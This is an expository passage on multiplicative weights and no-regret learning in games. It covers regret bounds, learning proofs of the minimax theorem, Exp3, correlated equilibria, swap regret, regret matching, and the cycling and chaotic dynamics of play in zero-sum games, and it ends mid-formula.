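Player A gives each of n actions a weight of 1. In every round, A plays each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Once the round is over, A multiplies each action's weight by

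exp(η × what the action would have earned in that round),

where η is the step size, a positive number that sets how strongly A reacts to payoffs. An action's weight is therefore always exp(η × its total payoff so far). A needs full feedback but doesn't need to know B's payoffs, or even to remember which actions A played.

Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. The step size is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so a win multiplies a weight by 4, a tie multiplies it by 2 and a loss leaves it unchanged. All triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

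| Round | Weights | A's probabilities | B plays | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | rock | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 1 | 29%, 57%, 14% | rock | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4, 16, 1 | 19%, 76%, 5% | scissors | 0.21 |
| 4 | 16, 16, 2 | 47%, 47%, 6% | paper | 0.29 |
| afterwards | 16, 32, 8 | | | |

A expects to earn 1.72 in total. Always playing paper would have earned 2.5, so A's regret is 0.78. Most of it comes from round 1, when A had not yet seen any payoffs and played paper only a third of the time. A step size this large is useful only for keeping the arithmetic simple.

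The rule grew out of research on prediction. In Littlestone and Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991; journal version 1994), a learner has a pool of prediction methods, doesn't know which are good, and combines them by a weighted vote. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended this to any choice with bounded losses and named the rule Hedge. Their example is a gambler who wants to do nearly as well as if his luckiest friend had placed every bet, so he splits each race's stake among several friends according to how well they have been betting.

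Freund and Schapire applied the rule to repeated games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), where they noted that Fudenberg and Levine had independently proposed an equivalent rule, cautious fictitious play. They developed the application further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras remark in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) that researchers have rediscovered the rule many times.

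### Smooth fictitious play with growing sensitivity

An action's total payoff after t rounds is t times its average payoff against B's empirical frequencies. Multiplicative weights is therefore smooth fictitious play with sensitivity β = ηt. If η = 0.03 and paper's average payoff is 0.01 higher than rock's, A is 1.03 times as likely to play paper as rock after 100 rounds and 20 times as likely after 10,000 rounds.

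Multiplicative weights, like smooth fictitious play, includes a reward for randomising. Bailey and colleagues write the rule as choosing the mixed strategy that maximises total payoff against B's past play plus 1/η times the strategy's entropy. The entropy term is at most (ln n)/η however long the game lasts, while differences between the actions' total payoffs can keep growing. Hartline notes that the derivation from random shocks also works, since A would play with the same probabilities by adding a fresh draw from an extreme value distribution to each action's total and choosing the action with the highest result.

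### The regret bound

Let every payoff lie between 0 and 1. After T rounds, A's expected regret is at most

(ln n)/η + ηT/8,

whatever B does, even if B knows A's probabilities before choosing each action. *Prediction Learning and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves this by tracking the sum of the weights. Let W_t be the sum after round t, so W_0 = n, and let G* be the total payoff of the best fixed action and G_A the total that A expected to earn.

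1. The sum of the weights is at least as large as the best action's weight, which is exp(ηG*). Therefore ln(W_T/W_0) ≥ ηG* − ln n.
2. A's probabilities are the actions' shares of the sum. In round t the sum therefore grows by a factor equal to the average of exp(η × payoff), taken over A's own probabilities.
3. By Hoeffding's lemma, if X is a random number between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of exp(ηX) is at most η × (the average of X) + η²/8. The logarithm of the growth factor in round t is therefore at most η × (A's expected payoff in that round) + η²/8.
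4. Adding up the T rounds gives ln(W_T/W_0) ≤ ηG_A + η²T/8.

Steps 1 and 4 give ηG* − ln n ≤ ηG_A + η²T/8, and dividing by η gives the bound. In the example above, the sum of the weights goes from 3 to 7, 21, 34 and 56, while paper's weight reaches 32. The sum is always at least the best action's weight, and it can grow quickly only if A is earning well, so A can't fall far behind that action.

Hoeffding's lemma follows from a little calculus. For a random number X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of exp(ηX) is a function of η that equals zero at η = 0 and has a slope there equal to the average of X. Its second derivative is always the variance of some random number between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4, so the function exceeds its tangent line at η = 0 by at most ½ × ¼ × η² = η²/8.

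The two parts of the bound are equal when η = √(8 ln n / T), and this is the best choice. It gives

regret ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

With three actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.03 and the bound is 74, or 0.0074 per round. With a thousand actions, the bound is 186, compared with √(nT) = 3,162 for Blackwell's method. The random draws can raise or lower A's actual earnings, with a standard deviation of at most √T/2, or 50 over 10,000 rounds.

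### Where the regret comes from

A loses (ln n)/η by reacting slowly. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. After t rounds, A still plays the bad action with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηt)). Adding up these probabilities over a long game gives an expected loss of about (ln 2)/η.

The ηT/8 term comes from reacting to leads that don't last. Suppose the two actions take turns paying 1, with the other paying 0. When their totals are level, A earns ½ on average. In the next round, the action that has just pulled ahead pays 0, and A plays the other with probability 1/(1 + exp(η)), or about ½ − η/4. A therefore earns about η/4 less than ½ in every second round, which adds up to about ηT/8 over T rounds.

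Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an opponent can impose both losses in the same game. Their opponent alternates between the actions for most of the game, then gives a single action a payoff in each of the last T^(3/4) rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, A loses about 26 during the 9,000 alternating rounds and 30 during the last 1,000, a total of 56 against a bound of 59. With more actions, the opponent splits them into two groups for the alternating rounds. Gravin and colleagues prove that for any even number of actions, the worst-case regret of multiplicative weights with the best step size approaches √(T ln n / 2) as T grows, so nobody can improve the analysis further.

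### Why no other rule does much better

Another rule might do better than multiplicative weights, but not by much. Blum and Mansour show this with a coin flip in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. In each round, a fair coin decides which of two actions pays 1, and the other pays 0. Every rule earns T/2 on average over T rounds, because past flips don't help predict the next one. But one action will usually have paid more often than the other by chance, and the better action's expected total is about T/2 + 0.4√T. Over 10,000 rounds, any rule therefore has an expected regret of about 40, while multiplicative weights guarantees a regret of at most 59.

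If each of n actions pays 1 or 0 by an independent fair coin flip in each of T rounds, and n is large, the best action earns about √(T ln n / 2) more than T/2. Multiplicative weights is therefore optimal in the limit as the numbers of rounds and actions both grow large.

Some dependence on ln n in the regret bound is unavoidable, even in very short games. In an example from Blum and Mansour, a random half of the actions have a payoff of 1 in round 1, a random half of those do so again in round 2, and so on, while all other payoffs are 0. With 1,024 actions, two of them earn 9 over the first nine rounds, but no rule has an expected total above 4.5.

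These are worst-case bounds, and a player can do much better when some action is nearly perfect. If the best action's total payoff is only L below the maximum possible, and A sets the step size based on L, *Prediction Learning and Games* gives a regret bound of √(2L ln n) + ln n. With three actions, L = 100 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 16 instead of 74.

### When the length of the game is unknown

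The best step size depends on T. If A keeps playing with a fixed η, the regret can grow by η/8 per round indefinitely, and it does so against alternating payoffs. The regret grew in the same way in the previous section when smooth fictitious play had sensitivity β = t, which amounts to multiplicative weights with a fixed step size.

One remedy is to guess a length, then double the guess and restart with a smaller step size each time the game outlasts it. This gives a regret bound about 3.4 times the bound for a known length. Shrinking the step size gradually gives a smaller bound. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) proves that with η = 2√(ln n / t) in round t, regret is at most √(T ln n) after every number of rounds T. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 105, which is 41% more than the bound for a known length. With this step size, the player's sensitivity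 to average payoffs grows in proportion to √t.

### Two learners in a zero-sum game

Now suppose that A and B play a zero-sum game for T rounds with mixed strategies x_1, …, x_T and y_1, …, y_T. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of these strategies, and let v be A's average payoff, which is also B's average loss. A's payoff from a fixed strategy x′ depends only on ȳ, and B's loss from a fixed y′ depends only on x̄. So

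A's average regret = max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ) − v,

B's average regret = v − min over y′ of u(x̄, y′).

When we add these, v cancels, because what B pays is what A receives. What remains is the duality gap:

gap(x̄, ȳ) = A's average regret + B's average regret.

This holds for any two sequences of strategies, however the players chose them. So if both players have small regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. In a game that isn't zero-sum, the payoffs don't cancel, and small regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to equilibrium.

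If the players see only each other's drawn actions, we can apply the same equation to the empirical frequencies of those actions. The randomness of the draws adds an error that also shrinks like 1/√T.

### Proving the minimax theorem by learning

We can also use the equation to prove von Neumann's minimax theorem. A player can't do worse by going second, so the value when B commits first is at least the value when A does. To prove the theorem, we have to show that the two values are equal.

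Suppose both players use multiplicative weights for T rounds. If B committed to ȳ, A could earn max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ), so the value when B goes first is at most this. If A committed to x̄, A would get at least min over y′ of u(x̄, y′), so the value when A goes first is at least this. The two values therefore differ by at most the duality gap of x̄ and ȳ, which is the sum of the average regrets. That sum tends to zero as T grows, but the two values don't depend on T, so they are equal. Blum and Mansour present the argument in this form, and it works with any no-regret rule.

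In the version by Freund and Schapire, only A learns. In each round B sees A's current mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. No fixed action could have done better for B in any round, so B's regret is zero or negative, and

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ A's average regret.

The bound depends on the number of A's actions but not on the number of B's. B could have a billion actions, as long as we can find its best response to a given strategy of A. B's average strategy uses at most T actions, because B plays one action in each of the T rounds.

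Freund and Schapire used this for boosting, which combines rough predictors into an accurate one. A's actions are the examples in a training set, B's are simple prediction rules, and A scores a point when B's rule gets A's example wrong. Suppose that, however A spreads probability over the examples, B can find a rule that is right with probability at least 60%. A then earns at most 0.4 per round. Once A's average regret is below 0.1, fewer than half of B's rules are wrong on any one example, so a majority vote of the rules gets every example right. With 1,000 examples, this takes at most 346 rounds.

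### How many rounds it takes

The rock-paper-scissors tables in earlier sections used payoffs from −1 to 1, which doubles every regret compared with payoffs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the gap of the players' average strategies is at most 2√(2 ln n / T) if both use multiplicative weights, and at most √(2 ln n / T) if one of them best-responds instead. Here are the numbers of rounds needed for a gap of 0.01.

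| Method | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play, both starting with rock | 17,800 in the actual run |
| Fictitious play, by Shapiro's bound, ignoring constants | 100 million |
| Multiplicative weights for both players | at most 88,000 |
| Multiplicative weights against a best-responding player | at most 22,000 |

Fictitious play reaches the target sooner than multiplicative weights is guaranteed to. But the 17,800 figure for fictitious play comes from a single run of one game, while the figures for multiplicative weights are upper bounds for every zero-sum game with three actions per player and payoffs in this range. Multiplicative weights can be far faster. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with equal weights and update on each other's probabilities, they play the equilibrium in every round.

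The guarantee matters more in larger games. In Daskalakis and Pan's colour-matching game, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, fictitious play with ten colours and unlucky tie-breaking would need about 10^20 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants. Multiplicative weights needs at most about 46,000 when both players use it. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, the rate Karlin conjectured for fictitious play, whatever the payoffs within that range.

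### Learning from one's own payoff alone

With payoff-only feedback, A can't update every weight correctly after each round and has to find out about the actions by trying them.

Blum and Mansour describe a simple way to do this. A divides the game into blocks, keeps the same probabilities throughout a block, and tries each action once at a random moment within it. At the end of the block, A updates the weights, treating each action's sampled payoff as its average for the block. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, there are 223 blocks of about 45 rounds each, and A uses about 670 rounds for sampling. Average regret still goes to zero, but more slowly, as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

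A more efficient rule, Exp3, learns from every round and estimates the payoffs the player didn't see. *Gambling in a rigged casino*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, presents it for a gambler choosing among slot machines. Let an action's loss be 1 minus its payoff. If A plays an action that had probability p and has a loss of ℓ, A records a loss of ℓ/p for that action and zero for all the others, then updates the weights with these recorded losses. An action with probability 1/17 and a loss of 1 gets a recorded loss of 17, but A plays it only about once in 17 rounds. Every action's recorded loss therefore equals its true loss on average.

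These estimates are much noisier than the truth, and the noise enters the proof in step 3. The η²/8 for each round becomes η²/2 times the average of the squared recorded losses, weighted by A's probabilities. If A plays an action with probability p, its contribution is p × (ℓ/p)² = ℓ²/p, and this happens with probability p, so each action adds ℓ² ≤ 1 on average. The total is at most n, which gives

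regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηnT/2,

or √(2nT ln n) at the best step size. With three actions and 10,000 rounds this is 257, about three and a half times the bound for a player with full feedback. The dependence on n is now mostly a square root, because each round tells A about one action instead of all n.

Auer and colleagues' own version adds up payoffs instead of losses. An action gets no credit in rounds when A doesn't play it, so A might abandon a good action after an unlucky start. To prevent this, A plays a uniformly random action in a small share of rounds. With losses, A doesn't need to do this, because an unplayed action accumulates no losses while the others do, so its probability recovers.

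The bound of √(2nT ln n) assumes that B's actions don't depend on A's earlier draws. If B does react to them, noise in the estimates can make A's regret much larger in some runs. Later variants add a small bonus to the estimates of rarely played actions, which keeps regret near √(nT ln n) with high probability even when B reacts.

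## What do no-regret players converge to outside zero-sum games?

The average strategies of no-regret players converge to Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as the previous section showed, but in other games the players can be far from any Nash equilibrium.

In the demand-or-yield game, the player who demands earns 2, the one who yields earns 1, and both earn nothing if their choices match. If the players take turns, with A demanding in odd rounds and B in even rounds, each earns 1.5 per round on average. Against an opponent who demands half the time, always demanding would earn 1 and always yielding 0.5, so neither player has any regret. But the best response to an opponent who demands half the time is to demand, so the players' frequencies don't form a Nash equilibrium. The frequencies also omit the coordination between the players, since exactly one of them demands in each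 round.

### Two weaker kinds of equilibrium

To describe such play we need the joint distribution. Let z(a, b) be the probability that A plays a and B plays b. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from z and privately tells each player only their own. Aumann proposed in 1974 to call z a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommended action after seeing it. For player A, this means that for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

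sum over b of z(a, b) × [u_A(a′, b) − u_A(a, b)] ≤ 0,

where u_A is A's payoff. The same must hold for B. Taking turns in the demand-or-yield game passes this test, because a player who hears "yield" knows that the other is about to demand.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978, the players have less freedom. Each must choose before the draw between following the recommendation, whatever it turns out to be, and playing one fixed action without hearing it. For every action a′,

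sum over a and b of z(a, b) × [u_A(a′, b) − u_A(a, b)] ≤ 0,

and again the same must hold for B.

Summing the first inequality over all recommendations a gives the second, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because when players randomise independently, a recommendation carries no information about what the other player will do. Conversely, a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium.

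### Why the record of play approaches these sets

Let z_T(a, b) be the share of the first T rounds in which A played a and B played b. If we put z_T into the coarse inequality, the left side is A's average regret for not always playing a′, which is what A would have earned per round by always playing a′ minus what A did earn. So if no player's average regret exceeds ε, z_T violates no coarse inequality by more than ε. If ε tends to zero as T grows, every limit point of z_T satisfies the inequalities exactly, and the distance from z_T to the coarse set tends to zero.

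The argument for correlated equilibrium is the same, with swap regret in place of regret. Swap regret measures complaints such as "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead", an example from Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* (2007). Let f be a rule that replaces each action a with some action f(a). A's average swap regret is the largest value, over all such rules, of

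sum over a and b of z_T(a, b) × [u_A(f(a), b) − u_A(a, b)].

If this tends to zero for every player, each correlated inequality holds in the limit.

Both arguments work for any number of players and any learning rules. Farina proves a general version in which, for any chosen set of replacements, a player's average regret against that set bounds what the player could gain from any replacement in it. With multiplicative weights, three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the record after 10,000 rounds satisfies the coarse inequalities to within 0.0074, apart from the randomness of the draws.

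A player can have almost no regret but high swap regret. When both players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and start with rock, they tie in every round. Each player's action frequencies approach one third, so no fixed action would have earned noticeably more. But a player who had replaced every rock with paper, every paper with scissors and every scissors with rock would have won every round. This example shows that the joint distributions of Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can differ even in two-player zero-sum games. Hartline writes that the three notions coincide in these games, which is right about the payoffs and each player's own frequencies.

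### A game in which the three notions come apart

Hartline distinguishes the three notions with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 for each player.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | −6, −6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| paper | 1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, 1 |
| scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −6, −6 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action one third of the time. They tie in a third of the rounds and earn −2 each on average.

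Suppose a mediator draws one of the six cells without a tie, each with probability 1/6. A player told "paper" knows the other is equally likely to have rock or scissors, so paper earns 0 on average. Rock would earn (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5 and scissors (−1 − 6)/2 = −3.5. By symmetry, following the other recommendations is also best, so this is a correlated equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0 for each player. Players can reach it without a mediator. If they start at rock against scissors and take turns best-responding to each other's current action, they cycle through all six cells, spending equal time in each.

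Finally, suppose the mediator uses only two cells, paper against scissors and scissors against paper, with equal probability. Each player again earns 0. A player who commits in advance to rock also earns 0, while paper would earn −3.5 and scissors −2.5. No commitment does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told "paper" knows that the other has scissors and can turn a loss into a win by switching to rock.

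| Cells used | Average payoff | Gain from the best fixed action | Gain from the best replacement of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine equally | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| the six without ties | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| paper–scissors and scissors–paper | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Calibrated forecasts

The first rule that leads players to correlated equilibrium has them forecast the opponent's actions and best-respond, as in fictitious play, but with better forecasts, ones that are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proves that if each player best-responds to calibrated forecasts of the other's actions, and always breaks a given tie the same way, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

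In every round where A played rock, A's forecast was a mixture to which rock is a best response. Rock's advantage over any other action is linear in B's probabilities, so rock is also a best response to the average of these forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, that average matches what B actually did in those rounds. A therefore couldn't have done better by replacing rock with another action, and the same holds for A's other actions. In fictitious play, the forecast matches B's frequencies over the whole record, but it can be badly wrong about the rounds in which A chose a particular action.

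The condition on ties matters. Suppose both players in matching pennies always forecast a 50% chance of heads, and both show tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated and every action is a best response, but A wins every round.

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points every day. Foster and Vohra show that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the opponent does. Their method treats each possible forecast as an action and ensures little regret for not having replaced any one forecast with another.

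### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) needs no forecasts. For every pair of actions j and k, the player keeps track of

D_t(j, k) = (1/t) × sum, over the past rounds in which A played j, of [u_A(k, b) − u_A(j, b)],

where b is B's action in that round. This is how much more A would have earned per round by playing k whenever A played j. If A's last action was j, then in the next round A switches to each other action k with probability

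max(D_t(j, k), 0) / μ

and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ must be large enough that repeating j always has a positive probability.

Suppose A has played 20 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors and chose rock in eight of them, including the last. In those eight rounds B showed paper five times, rock once and scissors twice. Rock earned −3 in total, while paper would have earned −1 and scissors 4. So D(rock, paper) = 2/20 = 0.1 and D(rock, scissors) = 7/20 = 0.35. With μ = 5, A switches to paper with probability 2% and to scissors with probability 7%, and otherwise plays rock again.

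If every player uses this rule, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The players never compute a best response, and they sometimes choose an action that is better than the last one but not the best. It is essential that they sometimes keep their current action even when another looks better. If they always switched, they could keep switching in step, like the two players described earlier who earn nothing because their choices always match. With some chance of staying put, one of them eventually switches while the other doesn't.

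An opponent who knows the rule can keep A's swap regret positive. For protection against every opponent, Hart and Mas-Colell let A ignore the last action and instead play a mixed strategy q that satisfies, for every action j,

sum over k of q(k) × R(k, j) = q(j) × sum over k of R(j, k),

where R is the positive part of D. We can think of q(j) × R(j, k) as a flow from j to k. The equation requires that as much flows into each action as out of it. The expected change in the regrets is then at right angles to the positive regrets, as in Blackwell's method, and every regret shrinks like 1/√t.

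The earlier rule from Blackwell's method is a simpler version of regret matching. It doesn't distinguish between A's past actions, so it doesn't control swap regret. Poker programs use it in a training method called counterfactual regret minimization, which applies the rule separately at each decision point.

### One learner per action

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret rule into a rule with no swap regret. A player with n actions runs n copies of the original rule, such as multiplicative weights, one for each action.

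1. Copy i recommends a mixed strategy q_i.
2. A finds a mixed strategy p such that p(j) = sum over i of p(i) × q_i(j) for every action j, and plays it.
3. A sees the payoffs of all actions and passes them on to copy i after multiplying them by p(i).

If one copy recommends (0.8, 0.2) and the other (0.4, 0.6), then p = (2/3, 1/3). Choosing a copy with these probabilities and following its recommendation gives the first action a probability of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3, the same as playing p directly.

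Because of this balance, following the copies is the same as playing p, so the copies' total payoff equals A's own expected payoff. Each copy i has low regret on the payoffs it receives, so it does nearly as well on them as any fixed action f(i) would. Together, these fixed actions would earn what A would have earned by replacing each action i with f(i). A's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

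The sum of the n regrets grows more slowly than n because each copy receives only a fraction of the payoffs, and the fractions add up to 1. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds the average swap regret after T rounds by 2√(n ln n / T). For 1,000 actions, this bound guarantees an average swap regret of 0.1 after about 2.8 million rounds, compared with 346 for ordinary regret.

Blum and Mansour also adapt the method to players who see only their own payoffs, as in their example of a driver who learns only the travel time of the route taken. If every driver keeps swap regret small, the record of their route choices approaches a correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than the one traffic engineers usually assume.

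### Very large games

Blum and Mansour asked whether a player who may use mixed strategies could avoid the factor of n. In 2023, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*) and Peng and Rubinstein (*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*) independently found that this is possible.

Their method uses d learners that work at different speeds. The fastest updates every round and restarts every M rounds. The next one updates every M rounds, using the average payoffs from those rounds, and restarts every M² rounds, and so on. A plays the average of the learners' d mixed strategies, and the process lasts M^d rounds.

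Let B_h be what a player would earn per round by using the best fixed action in each block of M^h rounds. A learner that updates every M^h rounds keeps its strategy constant within those blocks, so no replacement rule can raise its earnings above B_h. If M is large enough for each learner to have a regret of at most ε, the learner earns at least B_{h+1} − ε. Swapping actions therefore gains at most B_h − B_{h+1} + ε. The intermediate terms cancel when we average over the d learners. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, A's swap regret is at most 1/d + ε.

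The number of actions now matters only through M, which grows like ln n, but d must grow as the target swap regret shrinks. For 1,000 actions and a swap regret of 0.1, even the best choice of d gives a bound of about 10^49 rounds, so Blum and Mansour's method is far better there. Both teams prove that some such tradeoff is unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues show that any rule needs either about n/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number that grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

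The new method is useful when n is extremely large. In a sequential game such as poker, an action is a complete plan for every possible situation, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. For any fixed accuracy, both teams can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium of such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which many researchers had thought impossible. The conference tutorial *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) places this method among several newer tools for games with complicated strategies, where players may consider richer or more limited sets of replacements.

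### How little the coarse set rules out

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weak prediction. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) give an example in which this equilibrium allows players to use only strictly dominated actions. In story form, two friends each choose one of two cafés and earn 1 if they meet. Each can also pay a pointless fee of 0.1. Paying is strictly dominated because each friend always does better by going to their chosen café without paying.

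Suppose the friends always pay, and go together to one café on odd days and to the other on even days. Each earns 0.9 per day. A player who always went to the same café without paying would meet the friend only half the time and earn 0.5. Neither player has any regret, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it remains one for any fee up to 0.5. Players never pay in a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to go to a café and pay would gain by going there without paying.

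Some no-regret rules do lead to this outcome. Under one such rule, each friend follows an agreed timetable while their total regret stays below a fixed limit, and switches permanently to multiplicative weights if their regret exceeds it. This rule has vanishing regret against any opponent, because play before the switch adds at most a constant to total regret. Two friends who use it with the timetable above will pay the fee forever. The same construction works for any coarse correlated equilibrium that a repeating timetable can produce, so the no-regret property alone can't rule out any of them.

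The familiar rules behave much better. In multiplicative weights, the weight of "pay" relative to "don't pay" at the same café shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1η) every round. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show more generally that a large class of no-regret rules, including the simpler version of regret matching, come to resemble fictitious play. These rules choose only actions with positive regret, meaning actions that would have earned more than the player did. Once the player's largest regret is below ε, the best fixed action would have earned less than ε more than the player did, so any action with positive regret is within ε of a best response to the opponent's frequencies.

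Players who use such rules therefore eventually abandon strictly dominated actions, and the frequencies of their actions approach Nash equilibria in potential games. In Shapley's game, these frequencies approach either the Nash equilibrium or the cycle of fictitious play. Foster and Vohra show that this cycle is never close to a correlated equilibrium.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that fictitious play in continuous time has no regret against any opponent. When play proceeds in separate rounds, it can have regret, as when the two fictitious players in the demand-or-yield game earn nothing forever. This can't happen to no-regret players, because if their frequencies of play approach a Nash equilibrium, they earn at least its payoffs in the long run.

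Keeping swap regret small excludes dominated actions but can still leave a wide range of outcomes. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, because the inequalities are linear in z. In the game with penalised ties, mixing the Nash equilibrium (payoff −2) with the six cells without ties (payoff 0) gives a correlated equilibrium with any payoff in between. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is the limit of play under some pair of calibrated forecasting rules, so calibration alone can't narrow the prediction beyond the set of correlated equilibria.

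The record of play also does not have to settle at a single correlated equilibrium. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's first rule, no player changes action once all regrets are zero. The record therefore either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, or repeatedly falls outside the set of correlated equilibria, by smaller and smaller distances.

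## Do the players' strategies settle from day to day?

When two players use multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium, but their strategies in each round can behave quite differently. Suppose two players, A and B, play matching pennies. A starts by showing heads with probability 60% and B with probability 50%. Both use a step size of ½ and update on each other's probabilities.

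| Round | A shows heads | B shows heads | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 46% | 35% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 30% | 51% | 0.09 |
| 11 | 44% | 76% | 0.16 |
| 15 | 84% | 53% | 0.32 |
| 19 | 54% | 9% | 0.57 |
| 24 | 4% | 56% | 0.96 |

The strategies circle the equilibrium and get further from it with each cycle. In round 24, A shows heads with probability 4%, although A's average over the previous 23 rounds is 49.5%.

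### Why play circles the equilibrium

The last column measures how far the players are from equilibrium. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between A's equilibrium strategy x* and A's current strategy x is

KL(x*, x) = sum over a of x*(a) × ln(x*(a) / x(a)).

The divergence is zero only if the two strategies are equal, and it grows without limit as the strategy compared with x* gives a probability closer and closer to zero to an action that x* uses. The table shows the sum of both players' divergences.

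The circling is easiest to explain in continuous time. An action's probability then grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus A's current expected payoff. Putting this into the formula shows that A's divergence changes at the rate

u(x, y) − u(x*, y),

which is what A earns now minus what A's equilibrium strategy would earn. B's divergence changes at the rate u(x, y*) − u(x, y), where y* is B's equilibrium strategy. If the equilibrium uses every action, then u(x*, y) and u(x, y*) both equal the value of the game, because every strategy earns the same against an opponent's equilibrium strategy. The two rates therefore add up to zero. The player who is currently winning moves away from equilibrium exactly as fast as the loser moves towards it.

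In matching pennies, this means that p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, where p and q are the players' probabilities of heads. If A starts at 75% and B at 50%, both probabilities swing between 25% and 75% forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Play can therefore fail to settle even though each player's average regret falls like 1/t, much faster than the 1/√t that players can guarantee in separate rounds.

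If no equilibrium uses every action, the divergence falls until the players have almost abandoned the actions that no equilibrium uses. They then circle among the remaining actions. But play settles if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses one action.

### Why the circle becomes a spiral

In separate rounds, A's divergence changes by

ln(average of exp(η × payoff), taken over A's probabilities) − η × u(x*, y).

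The regret proof for multiplicative weights used Hoeffding's lemma to bound this logarithm from above. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the logarithm is also at least η × u(x, y). The total divergence therefore changes by at least η times the sum of the two continuous-time rates. That sum is zero, so the divergence never falls. It grows in every round unless each player's actions all earn the same, which happens only at equilibrium.

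Bailey and Piliouras conclude in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that day-to-day play moves away from the equilibrium and towards strategies in which some probabilities are close to zero. They show that this also happens when the players use different or gradually decreasing step sizes. Bailey and colleagues found that strategies also diverge when the players update on each other's drawn actions instead of their probabilities.

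The players spiral outward more slowly when the step size η is smaller. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, a lap takes about 2π/η rounds, and the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² per round. For a game of 10,000 rounds with payoffs from −1 to 1, the step size that minimizes the regret bound is about 0.012. With that step size, the players complete about 19 laps while their distance from equilibrium roughly doubles. Players who tune their step size to the length of the game will therefore circle many times without getting near the edge, unless they start near it.

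If the players see only drawn actions, however, chance can take them there. Suppose B shows heads with probability 50% throughout and A uses the same step size. If the number of heads B shows is one standard deviation from its average, A's probability of heads moves from 50% to about 91% or 9% by the end.

If the players continue for much longer with a fixed step size, they do reach the edge. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, shows that if the only equilibrium uses every action and the step size is small, at least two action probabilities repeatedly rise above a fixed level and fall below any level we choose, however small. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that in rock-paper-scissors both players can start as close to equilibrium as we like and still end up each choosing a single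 action almost all the time. They eventually leave such a state, but slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and payoffs from −1 to 1, an action whose probability has fallen to one in a million needs at least 544 rounds to return to 5%.

### Chaos

Day-to-day play is also hard to forecast. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, follow a small patch of starting points, measured by the actions' total payoffs. In matching pennies, we can describe each player by the log odds of heads, ln(p/(1 − p)) for A. One round then multiplies the area of a small patch by

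1 + 16η² × p(1 − p)q(1 − q),

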